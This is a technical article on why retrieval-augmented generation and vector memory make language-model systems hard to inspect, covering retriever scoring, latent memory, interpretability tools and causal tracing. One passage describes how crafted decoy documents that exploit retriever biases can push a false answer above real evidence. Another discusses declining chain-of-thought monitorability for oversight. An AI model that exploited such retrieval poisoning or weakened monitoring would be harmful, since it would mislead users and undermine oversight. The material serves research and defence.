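# Retrieval and vector memory as sources of opaque reasoning in language-model systems

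## How retrieval and vector memory work, and what can be hidden in them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages from a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or a body of case law, and adds them to a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it writes an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, when they connected a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Many assistants now run the same kind of search over notes saved from earlier sessions. Engineers call these notes the system's memory.

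A model without retrieval answers from its weights, the numbers that training fixed. What it can state from those alone is its parametric knowledge. It is difficult to determine what knowledge a network stores, and where, which *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gave as a reason for building a retrieval system at Google. Anyone with access can read the text such a system fetches, but neural networks do the fetching and the reading too, and some newer memory systems don't use text at all. It is therefore unclear how much easier these systems are to inspect than a model working alone.

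### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages, the units that the system will store, retrieve and show to the model. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder then converts each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give related texts similar embeddings. The system stores each embedding with its passage in an index.

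The retriever scores stored passages against a query. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes the retriever that Lewis and colleagues adopted and explains why it embeds passages in advance. A network that read the question and passage together could compare them more finely, but it would have to process every passage again for each new question. Comparing two vectors takes little computation, and the passages' vectors can be stored before a question arrives. However, the encoder then has to condense each passage without any information about what people will later ask of it.

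When a question arrives, an encoder embeds that as well, and the retriever computes a score for each passage. A common choice is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The dot product q · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1, so the dot product equals the cosine.

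Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for this invented example. Suppose a shop's assistant receives the question "Can I return the earphones I opened three weeks ago?", whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and the shop's index holds three passages.

| Passage | Text | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Customers may return goods within 30 days of purchase. | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
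| B | For hygiene reasons, in-ear items become final sale once unsealed. | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
| C | To return earphones, bring them to any branch with the receipt. | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |

A retriever set to return the top two results returns A and C and drops B. The software adds A and C to the prompt with the question, and the model answers that yes, the customer is within the 30 days and should bring the receipt. Both sources are genuine and support what the answer takes from them, but the answer is wrong because B held the exception. A customer who checked A and C would be reassured. To find the fault, someone has to look at the results ranked below the top two, which is possible only if the operator's software kept the ranked list.

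How systems combine their passages has changed since 2020 in a way that bears on inspection. Lewis and colleagues ran their model once for each passage and added up the results, so that in the simpler of their two versions the probability of an answer was

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y the answer, and z runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading that passage. Every passage thus had an explicit weight. The usual practice now is to put all the passages into one prompt, and whatever weighing goes on happens inside the model.

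Even the explicit weights on passages left room for doubt about where words came from. Lewis and colleagues had the other version of the system, which could draw on a different passage for each word, write a quiz clue about Hemingway. As it wrote "Sun", the weight on a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* was high. The weights then flattened out, which suggested that the model no longer needed any particular passage to finish the title. The same kind of model without retrieval also completed the title when given the opening words. Apparently the passage prompted the start of the title and parametric knowledge supplied the rest. Provenance, meaning whether a claim came from the supplied text or from parametric knowledge, can therefore change partway through a phrase.

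Many systems now search more than once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from a single search to agentic RAG, in which the model writes a query, reads the results, and then writes another query or stops. Each new query depends on the earlier results. In the shop example, a model that had seen passage B might have searched next for the definition of "in-ear items". A model that saw only A and C would have no reason to run that search, so omitting B from the first results also affects what the system looks for later.

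### Memory, and two uses of a vector

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, to pursue a goal. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's memory into three processes: formation (turning part of what happened into a candidate memory), evolution (merging it with older entries, resolving conflicts and discarding what seems useless) and retrieval. Retrieval is often the search just described, and Mishra and colleagues compare it to RAG over the agent's own history.

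RAG and memory differ in where the text comes from. People outside the system usually wrote the documents in a RAG collection, and the originals still exist. The system itself wrote a memory such as "the user prefers cheap flights", perhaps from a remark about one particular trip, and may since have rewritten it. Hu and colleagues describe the historical distinction as one between static sources and an evolving store, though they concede that it has blurred. Both are called vector-indexed text memory here, meaning saved text that the system finds by comparing embeddings and that the model reads as text. An operator can open, correct or delete an entry.

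Latent memory consists of saved vectors or activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes) that the model reads directly, with no text in between. The clearest example is *Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, October 2026), which uses the same embeddings as an ordinary search index. It encodes each document once with a standard embedding model, as any RAG system would. A trained module then reads all the stored embeddings in light of the question and produces 16 new vectors, instead of ranking the documents and fetching the best ones. These vectors are the same size as the language model's word vectors, and the system places them before the question as if they were 16 words. The language model itself stays unchanged.

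In the shop's system, an embedding works like a call number in a library. The system uses it to find a passage, and the model never receives the embedding itself. In Memorilla, the model receives the embedding as the content. The two systems could store identical vectors, so an auditor who looked only at those vectors could not tell the systems apart. Memorilla would have no cutoff between second and third place, so passage B would have some chance to influence the answer. But there would also be no list of passages to check, and no one could tell from the 16 vectors whether the hygiene exception had survived.

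There are still good reasons to build such systems. On FactKG, a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, Memorilla reached 84.33 percent accuracy, against 80.43 percent for the same model with all the documents in its prompt, and used 108 times fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) to represent the documents. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, says latent memory saves tokens and time but sacrifices transparency and editability. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) likewise calls it "largely opaque and difficult to interpret". Hu and colleagues count the low readability as an advantage where privacy matters. These assessments of readability are judgements about the format, not measurements of how much an investigator could recover with effort.

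### What "opaque" can mean

People apply the word to several conditions that call for quite different remedies.

A system's workings may be hidden from its user. *Trust Me on This* (2026) describes people receiving a few sentences, often without seeing the sources or being warned that the search was incomplete. The customer with the earphones cannot see passage B, though the shop's engineer perhaps can. This poses no scientific mystery, and a change to the interface or a duty to disclose would fix it.

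Or the record may exist and still not explain the behaviour. Even with the question, the three scores, the full prompt and the answer, the engineer can't tell why the encoder placed B so far from a question about opened earphones, or whether "30 days" came from passage A or from the model's general familiarity with return policies. The ranking is a poor guide to what the model used. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) ran three open models with different subsets of the retrieved passages and measured how much each passage changed the output. The models frequently ignored the top-ranked passage or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. With three passages, such mismatches affected over 70 percent of queries in some set-ups. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply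 to the largest systems, but a log of the ranking would not have revealed the mismatches in any of the models tested.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variable transparency, where people understand the snapshots of a system's state, from algorithmic transparency, where people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the system reached its output. A good RAG log offers a fair amount of variable transparency and much less algorithmic transparency.

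Some states are unreadable even to the operator, such as Memorilla's 16 vectors, at least with the methods its paper reports. That qualification matters because Engels and colleagues studied a case that at first looked just as unreadable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, refines a whole block of text over many steps and passes vectors from each step to the next. When they reduced those vectors to the few most probable tokens at each position, benchmark scores held up, and most of the remaining tokens were early guesses at the final text. This finding lowered their estimate of the model's opaque serial depth, the longest computation it can do without passing through a readable step, from 28.6 to 1.1 times that of its ordinary counterpart. They warn against generalising because this model's design happens to push its vectors toward those of real words. Calling a state unreadable is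 best taken as a claim about present tools, to be checked for each system.

### The model's own account

Besides the logs, overseers sometimes have a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many laboratories and institutes, argues that overseers should use this text and gives two reasons to expect it to be informative. On hard tasks, a standard model has to write down intermediate results because its design gives it no other way to carry out a long series of steps. On easier tasks, it may write them down out of habit, which the paper treats as a much weaker reason. The chain of thought may therefore be less informative about retrieval, since copying a return period out of a passage takes hardly any reasoning.

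Monitorability is how well an overseer can infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what they can read, chiefly the chain of thought. Faithfulness is whether that text reflects the model's actual reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the two and tests, among other things, whether a human can read and follow the text. A chain of thought can be legible and faithful and still omit what went wrong. For example, "The policy allows 30 days, the customer bought them three weeks ago, so yes" is legible and may be faithful, but it does not mention passage B because B never reached the model.

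Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The reasoning text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, be readable, and match the computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and it must do better with the text than it would by watching actions alone. These conditions can all hold even when a passage is lost at the retrieval stage. Davies and Bearman also report that the conditions are getting harder to meet. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised related concerns about their own newest models. Written reasoning is therefore a less reliable way to make up for gaps in the retrieval record than it was a year ago.

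### Two claims about retrieval

The older claim is that retrieval makes a system easier to inspect. Guu and colleagues presented retrieval in 2020 as a more "modular and interpretable" way to hold knowledge. Lewis and colleagues explained that because their system's memory was raw text, people could read it and could also edit it to change the system's answers. They tested the second point with 82 world leaders who had changed between 2016 and 2018. With an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68 percent of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12 percent or less. Swapping the text changed the answers without retraining, which is strong evidence that the answers depended on the text, at least for short factual questions like these.

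The argument is still persuasive, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) repeats its contrast between retrieval and knowledge stored in weights, which is expensive to update and difficult to trace to its source. If a retrieved passage is wrong, someone can find it, correct it and run the question again. Citations also let readers follow a link and check the source themselves. In the studies reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), showing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, though the paper adds that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

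The opposing claim is that retrieval adds stages no one can explain and then makes the result seem more credible than it should. The first part of this claim is based on findings such as those of Randl and colleagues, who accept that sources make a model less opaque but find the interaction between retriever and model itself opaque. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey that calls transparency one of RAG's core promises, also acknowledges that systems behave opaquely when the search fails or the model overrides the retrieved material. In an early example, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8 percent right on one question set when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. They reported this as a strength, and it does help accuracy, but it also means that someone auditing the system will find correct answers alongside passages that do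 not contain them.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment in which 4,927 American adults rated answers taken from Google's AI search. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations increased trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but it is unclear whether checking lowered their trust, since people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

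Less is known about how often people check references at all. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems and recorded their mouse movements. Although the students had been asked to judge accuracy, they hovered over and clicked on references at rates below 25 percent for every system. ChatGPT's references got the most interaction, with rates of about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. The sample is small, and mouse movements are only a rough measure of attention. The students still gave most systems average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5, including some with poor references.

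## Why the search returned one passage and not another

In the shop example, passage B, which contains the hygiene exception, scored 0.60 and did not rank in the top two. That score came from training on other questions and passages, not from a rule that someone wrote.

### How training produces a score

The shop's retriever is a dual encoder, meaning that it embeds questions and passages separately. Developers train it on matched pairs, each consisting of a question and a passage that answers it. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

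L = −log [ exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, c⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, q is the question, c⁺ is the matching passage, and each c⁻ is a passage that doesn't match. The constant τ sets how much differences in score count.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and someone labelled passage A as the match for the earphones question. With the scores from the example, the loss would be about 0.2, and training would change the encoder little. If they had labelled passage B instead, the loss would be about 3.8, and training would adjust the encoder to raise B's score and lower the other two. Each adjustment changes weights that the encoder uses for every text, so B's score also depends on training pairs that have nothing to do with earphones.

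The loss only compares scores, so it doesn't require any particular number in an embedding to stand for refunds or hygiene. Applying the same rotation to every vector in the index and every question's vector would change the numbers in them without changing any scores. A high value in dimension 412 therefore doesn't explain why the search returned a passage.

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* warns that a high score may reflect how related two texts are overall but not the detail that determines relevance. Passage C, for example, is about returning earphones but doesn't cover opened ones.

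### Passages that never reach the log

Large systems usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which compares a question with only some of the stored vectors. One common design sorts the vectors into clusters beforehand and then checks only the clusters closest to the question. This is faster than checking every vector, but it can miss the best match because passages in the other clusters never get a score.

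Many systems then add a reranker. The retriever fetches perhaps a hundred candidates, and a second model reads the question together with each candidate and reorders them. A reranker can lift a passage from 23rd place to second, but it can't recover one that the first search missed. It also adds another score to explain. Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff call the scoring of such models "black-box" in *Understanding Wacky Weights* (2026).

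Passage B could be missing from the results because its score was low, because the search skipped its cluster, or because a reranker moved it down. If the log holds only the passages that reached the prompt, it doesn't show which of these happened.

Such a log can omit the passage that answers the query. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, searched a clinical collection for the laboratory monitoring that newborns need when they take oral retinoids, a class of drug. A passage about acne patients that did not mention children came fourth. The passage with the answer (blood lipids and liver function, every three months after the first check) came 23rd. Someone reading a log of the top ten would see a plausible passage on retinoid monitoring and no sign that the collection held a better one.

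### What embedding search gets wrong

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested which features of a passage raise its score. They took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts. They turned facts into questions and found the one sentence in each article that contained both the subject and the answer. They then built pairs of documents that differed in only one respect and compared their scores on 250 questions.

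The retrievers scored a document higher when it contained only the answer sentence than when the rest of the article followed, and higher when that sentence came at the start than when it came further down. Scores were also higher when the question and document used the same form of a name, such as "US" in both, than when one used "US" and the other "United States". Repeating the subject's name also raised scores, but by less. One retriever, the version of Contriever trained without labelled questions, on average scored documents containing the answer lower than documents that lacked it.

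Fayyaz and colleagues report these preferences as t-statistics, which show how clearly a difference stands out from noise, but not how many places a passage would drop in a real index. Still, the preference for literal matches may be one reason B did badly, since the customer wrote "earphones" and "opened" where B has "in-ear items" and "unsealed".

The team then combined the biases in pairs of documents. One document gave the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Six standard embedding retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4 to 2.4 percent of the pairs, and two other models did so in only about 8 percent. These documents are contrived, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary searches, but an attacker can write documents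 like them. When the team added a false answer to the first document, the retrievers ranked it above the real evidence every time, and a language model gave worse answers with that document than with no document.

A retriever's preference for some passages over others comes partly from its training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on synthetic sets with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end of each document. The models came to favour whichever position their training data had favoured, although some also kept older tendencies. Balancing the training set is therefore a practical remedy for whoever trains the encoder. A company that licenses an encoder usually can't see the training data, but it can test for weak spots. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots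 for particular entities, regular enough for small classifiers to predict.

### Whether the vectors are too small

A search may also miss passages because an embedding has too few numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) formalized this limit as a theorem in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

Suppose a collection holds n passages and the system returns k of them. For any set of k passages, someone might ask a question that calls for exactly that set. To return it, the system needs a question vector that scores higher with those k passages than with all the others, by some margin. Different sets need different question vectors, and the margin forces those vectors apart. They all have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, and a sphere has room for only so many points at a given spacing. More dimensions make more room. If every wanted passage must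 beat every unwanted one by at least 2γ, and d is the number of dimensions, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. With a gap of 0.2, a system that can return any 10 passages out of a million needs at least 52 dimensions. One that can return any 1,000 needs at least 3,296, while web-scale systems typically use fewer than 1,000. Real requirements are higher than the bound. When the team dropped language altogether and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 100 documents with two correct results per question needed more than 18 dimensions, against a bound of 4.

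The LIMIT test has 50,000 short documents listing things that invented people like, and 1,000 questions that each ask who likes one thing. Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a pool of 46 so that the questions cover nearly every possible pair. The best embedding model placed only 18.9 percent of the correct documents in its top 100. BM25, a decades-old method that counts matching words and gives rare ones more weight, placed 93.6 percent there. When the collection was cut to the 46 documents, the best embedding model still placed only 54.3 percent of the correct ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them and the 46 documents in one prompt.

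The theorem doesn't explain the low scores on the small version of LIMIT. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for its 46 documents when they adjust the vectors directly, but models with up to 4,096 dimensions still failed. They acknowledge that these failures point to other weaknesses.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the doubt. It proves that a search can achieve nearly the best possible margin with a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. This is compatible with the earlier bound, which for sets of 10 rises only from 23 to 100 dimensions as the collection grows from a thousand documents to a hundred billion. The number of passages to return matters far more than the collection's size, and an assistant that puts a handful of passages in a prompt is an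 easy case.

To find out why retrieval fails, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each question, a vector that would retrieve the correct documents as well as possible. These vectors found at least 95 percent of the correct documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the vectors produced by trained encoders rarely found more than 50 percent. Extra training helped mainly with the questions used for training. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to documents takes some reasoning, two encoders found 96 and 98 percent of the correct documents for training questions, but 15 and 25 percent for new ones.

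The vectors were calculated using the correct answers, so no real encoder should be expected to match them. But the result still changes the likely diagnosis for passage B. A query vector that would have retrieved the passage probably existed, but the encoder placed the customer's question elsewhere in the space.

### Retrievers whose scores come apart

One response is to use a retriever whose score is a sum of parts that people can read. BM25 already works this way, since each matching word adds a known amount to a passage's score. But it depends on exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents of the small LIMIT dataset with synonyms, BM25's benchmark score fell by more than 89 percent.

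SPLADE keeps the word-by-word sum and uses a language model to fill in related words. It represents a text as a list of weights, one for each entry in the model's vocabulary, nearly all of them zero. The score is

s(q, d) = Σ w_j(q) · w_j(d)

where w_j is the weight of word j in the question q or the document d. For passage B, SPLADE might add "opened" because the text has "unsealed", and the engineer could read off exactly how much that match contributed.

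The arithmetic behind a passage's score is exact, but the words that contribute to it can be misleading. Polyakov and colleagues describe an earlier study in which SPLADE expanded the query "androgen receptor define" with a comma at weight 68 and the word "is" at weight 70. Follow-up work with models restricted to parts of the vocabulary suggested that SPLADE can store useful signals in seemingly meaningless words. Polyakov and colleagues measured how common such additions are. They found more of them in models with larger vocabularies and fewer in models with stricter limits on the number of active words. The models used them mostly to do well on the kind of data they had trained on. An auditor might see that a comma contributed a tenth of a passage's score, but that would not explain the passage's ranking.

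ColBERT keeps a vector for every token. For each token in the question, it finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up those similarities. This gives a score for each matched pair, so the engineer could see whether "opened" was matched with "unsealed". The closeness of those two vectors is as hard to explain as before, because each is an embedding that depends on the surrounding text. Storage also grows with the length of the text, and scoring takes more computation than a single comparison, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes, though there are ways to compress the vectors.

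In return, the method can express more. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some collections a single vector per text would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors of modest total size are enough. The method does not fix the biases above, though, since ColBERT was one of the two models that reached only about 8 percent in the decoy test.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on LIMIT and on BEIR, a standard collection of 15 search datasets. The BEIR score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

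| Retriever | What the score breaks into | BEIR average | LIMIT, share found in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words in the text | 0.419 | 96% |
| SPLADE-v3 | Words in the text and words the model adds | 0.502 | 81% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Pairs of tokens | 0.547 | 87% |
| Contriever | Nothing readable | 0.415 | 5% |
| Contriever with Latent Terms | Learned features | 0.474 | 73% |

Nomic, a stronger single-vector model, reached 0.521 on BEIR, so readable parts don't have to reduce accuracy much. (The LIMIT figures depend on the set-up; Weller and colleagues got 55 percent from the same ColBERT model.) SPLADE's index isn't especially large either. For a collection of 8.8 million web passages, *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) lists 2.6 gigabytes for SPLADE and 0.67 for BM25. Uncompressed embeddings of 768 numbers each would take about 27 gigabytes.

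### Explaining an ordinary similarity score

A team that already has an embedding index may not want to replace it. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) divides an existing kind of similarity score among pairs of tokens. It starts from neutral reference inputs, which score zero against everything, and tracks how the score builds up along the path from the references to the real texts. Each pair of tokens gets a number, and the numbers add up to the score. In one example with a score of 0.82, the sum differed from the score by about 0.001 after 500 steps.

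To get that exactness, developers first have to adjust the encoder and fine-tune it. An approximate version works on any off-the-shelf model and correlates well with the exact one, according to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey. Neither the exactness nor the correlation shows that a person who reads the table could predict what the retriever would do with a different passage. Such tables are perhaps most useful for suggesting what to test. Fayyaz and colleagues used a related method on some of the 60 failed searches they examined, noticed apparent biases, and then built controlled experiments that confirmed them.

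A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to explain a vector in terms of concepts instead of tokens. It represents the vector as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands, and then rebuilds the vector from them. A language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short description of it, such as "infant health".

Park and colleagues trained one on the embeddings of 8.8 million passages and tested the descriptions on people. People who saw the descriptions for one passage picked it out of ten with 94 percent accuracy. People who saw a question, two passages and their features correctly predicted which passage the retriever would rank higher 90 to 94 percent of the time. The main results don't include a score for people who saw the passages without the features, so it is hard to tell how much the descriptions helped.

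The features also omit some of the information in the original vectors. When the team ran the search with vectors rebuilt from 32 active features per text, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.411 to 0.328. With 128 features it fell only to 0.371, but individual features became harder to interpret. An explanation based on 32 features therefore describes a somewhat less accurate retriever than the one that produced the ranking.

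Bouchacourt and Brison avoid that mismatch by ranking with the features themselves, so the explanation applies to the search that actually ran. Their method also helps explain the newborns example. The acne passage scored higher on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", words it repeated throughout. The passage with the answer scored higher on "infant health", where the acne passage scored zero, but still ranked lower. This is the most satisfying account of a near miss among these tools, but it is partial because the four features they display make up only 35 percent of the losing passage's score.

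Five medical experts read a feature's description and a passage, then judged whether the feature would activate. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 that had done best in an automated test. In that test, across a wider set of features, the correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.44 on the collection used for training and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections.

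Accuracy followed a similar pattern. With one encoder and 64 active features, the search score on the training collection rose from 53.1 to 57.1 out of 100, because the autoencoder had also learned from that collection's relevance labels. The score fell on all five other collections, in one case from 77.2 to 68.8.

A stricter test of a feature is to change it and see whether the results change as predicted. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) reports steering searches this way. Bouchacourt and Brison object that the experiment used the correct documents both to choose which features to amplify and to measure the improvement. In their view, the experiment shows that the features contain the relevant information, but not that an engineer could have found the right features to change without already knowing the correct documents.

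Latent Terms, the last row of the table, applies a sparse autoencoder to the encoder's token vectors before they are merged into one, then scores the resulting features with BM25. This raised Contriever's result on LIMIT from 5 to 73 percent without changing Contriever, so the encoder had captured a lot of information that its single-vector score did not use. The features vary in how well they explain a match. About a third track particular words and a tenth track narrow concepts. Most of the rest track broad topics such as software development, and a match on a broad topic does little to explain why one passage on that topic ranked above another.

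### Recovering the text from its vector

Embedding inversion starts from a vector and tries to reconstruct the text behind it. In 2020, researchers could recover over half of the words in a text but not their order, according to the short history in *ALGEN* (2025). *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) treated the task as a search for the text whose embedding comes closest to the target:

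x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stored vector, φ the encoder, and x any candidate text. The method, called vec2text, guesses a text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference between the two vectors to correct it, over and over. It sometimes recovered the original exactly.

Vec2text also needed a separately trained model for each encoder, with five million training examples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) removed that requirement, and *ALGEN* needs only a few leaked examples. Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to commercial encoders in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). For text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than a typical passage.

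These results matter for privacy, since a company that deletes its documents but keeps the vectors may still hold much of their content. They are less useful for explaining a search. The shop already has the text of passage B, and reconstructing it from the vector would not tell the engineer why the passage scored 0.60. At most, inversion could narrow the diagnosis. If the reconstruction included "final sale once unsealed", the encoder had kept the exception and the comparison with the question had failed to use it. If the phrase were missing, the encoder might have dropped it, or the inversion might have failed to recover it.

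## How the model weighs retrieved text against what it learned in training

In the shop example, the "30 days" could have come from passage A or from parametric knowledge, and the answer would read the same either way. To tell the sources apart, researchers interfere with parts of a model while it runs.

### Two routes to the same word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the prompt and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer adds two things:

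xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is a token's vector after layer l, aˡ comes from attention, and mˡ comes from a feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between tokens through many attention heads (Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024). Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and adds in information from them in proportion to those weights. Some heads mainly copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that complete repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads make the model more likely to predict B next.

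A feed-forward layer works on one token's vector at a time. Researchers commonly treat these layers as the main store of what a model learned in training. For example, a feed-forward layer can add information about Stockholm to the vector for "Sweden" even if the prompt never mentions Stockholm.

In this simple picture, "30" could reach the answer through attention to passage A, the feed-forward layers, or both. Because the layers add their contributions together, the final probability doesn't show how much came from each source.

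### Interventions on a single fact

Causal mediation analysis measures how much one internal state contributes to an outcome. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, applied it to ATLAS, a model that its developers trained together with a retriever. They chose questions that ATLAS could answer with or without a passage, such as "What is the capital of Iran?", and supplied a one-sentence passage. In one run the passage named Tehran, and in another it named Rome. They then pasted a single internal state from the Rome run into the Tehran run and measured how far the prediction moved:

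IE = Y(Tehran passage, state M from the Rome run) − Y(Tehran passage)

where Y = log [P(Rome) / P(Tehran)] and IE is the indirect effect of state M.

The states at the city's name had by far the largest effects, and those at other words in the passage had almost none. In a second experiment, the passage always named Rome, and the researchers added noise either to "Iran" or to the words that express the relation, such as "the capital of". Noise in either place affected whether ATLAS used the passage, about equally and mostly in the early layers. The later layers dealt more with the city. Farahani and Johansson conclude that ATLAS first assesses whether a passage is relevant and then copies from it.

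The assessment can go wrong, as some of their examples for the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" show.

| What the passage says about Milan | ATLAS's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It was made Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| People in Sweden have known of it since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| It has been famous since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| It was made Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

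The second passage contains nothing about Sweden's capital, but ATLAS copied "Milan" from it with slightly more confidence than from the first. In this example, the word "Sweden" in the passage was enough for ATLAS to copy the answer.

Feed-forward layers in the middle of ATLAS did more than attention to carry the copied city to the output, which doesn't fit the simple picture. Farahani and Johansson suggest that these layers translate between the model's encoder, which reads the input, and its decoder, which writes the output. Most current chat models have only a decoder. The main results also held for documents that ATLAS's own retriever found, but only after the researchers filtered out those with more than one subject or possible answer.

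*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) studied two decoder-only models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a short passage that contained the correct answer once, so the passage agreed with what the models already knew. When a model recalls a fact unaided, the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject (such as "the Space Needle" in a question about its city) have a large effect. The researchers corrupted the input and then restored those layers' original outputs. In Llama 2, this raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.2 without a passage, but by only 0.0375 with one.

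They also used attention knockout, which blocks the path between two tokens by setting the attention weight between them to zero. When a passage was present, blocking the path from the subject in the question to the final token lowered the answer's probability by less than 5 percent. Blocking the path from the answer word in the passage lowered it by up to 20 percent in Llama 2 and 25 percent in Phi-2. The output alone could not have revealed this difference, because the passage and the model's training both supported the same answer.

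Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models use parametric knowledge "minimally" when they have a passage, which may be too strong. When the researchers blocked the answer word, most of the answer's probability remained, so either the word also influenced the answer through other tokens or parametric knowledge supplied a fair amount of that probability. In the runs with a passage, the researchers had corrupted both the passage and the subject, and the remaining noise may explain part of the smaller effect.

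The size of the effect is also uncertain, though a companion paper agrees with the first on its direction. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect shrank tenfold in Llama 2, while the first paper reports fivefold. The companion paper also gives the 20 and 25 percent figures for a different test, blocking the subject when there is no passage.

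### The heads that copy

Later studies try to identify which attention heads do the copying. They usually hide a sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated document and ask the model about that sentence. A head counts as a retrieval head at a given step if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the token the model writes next.

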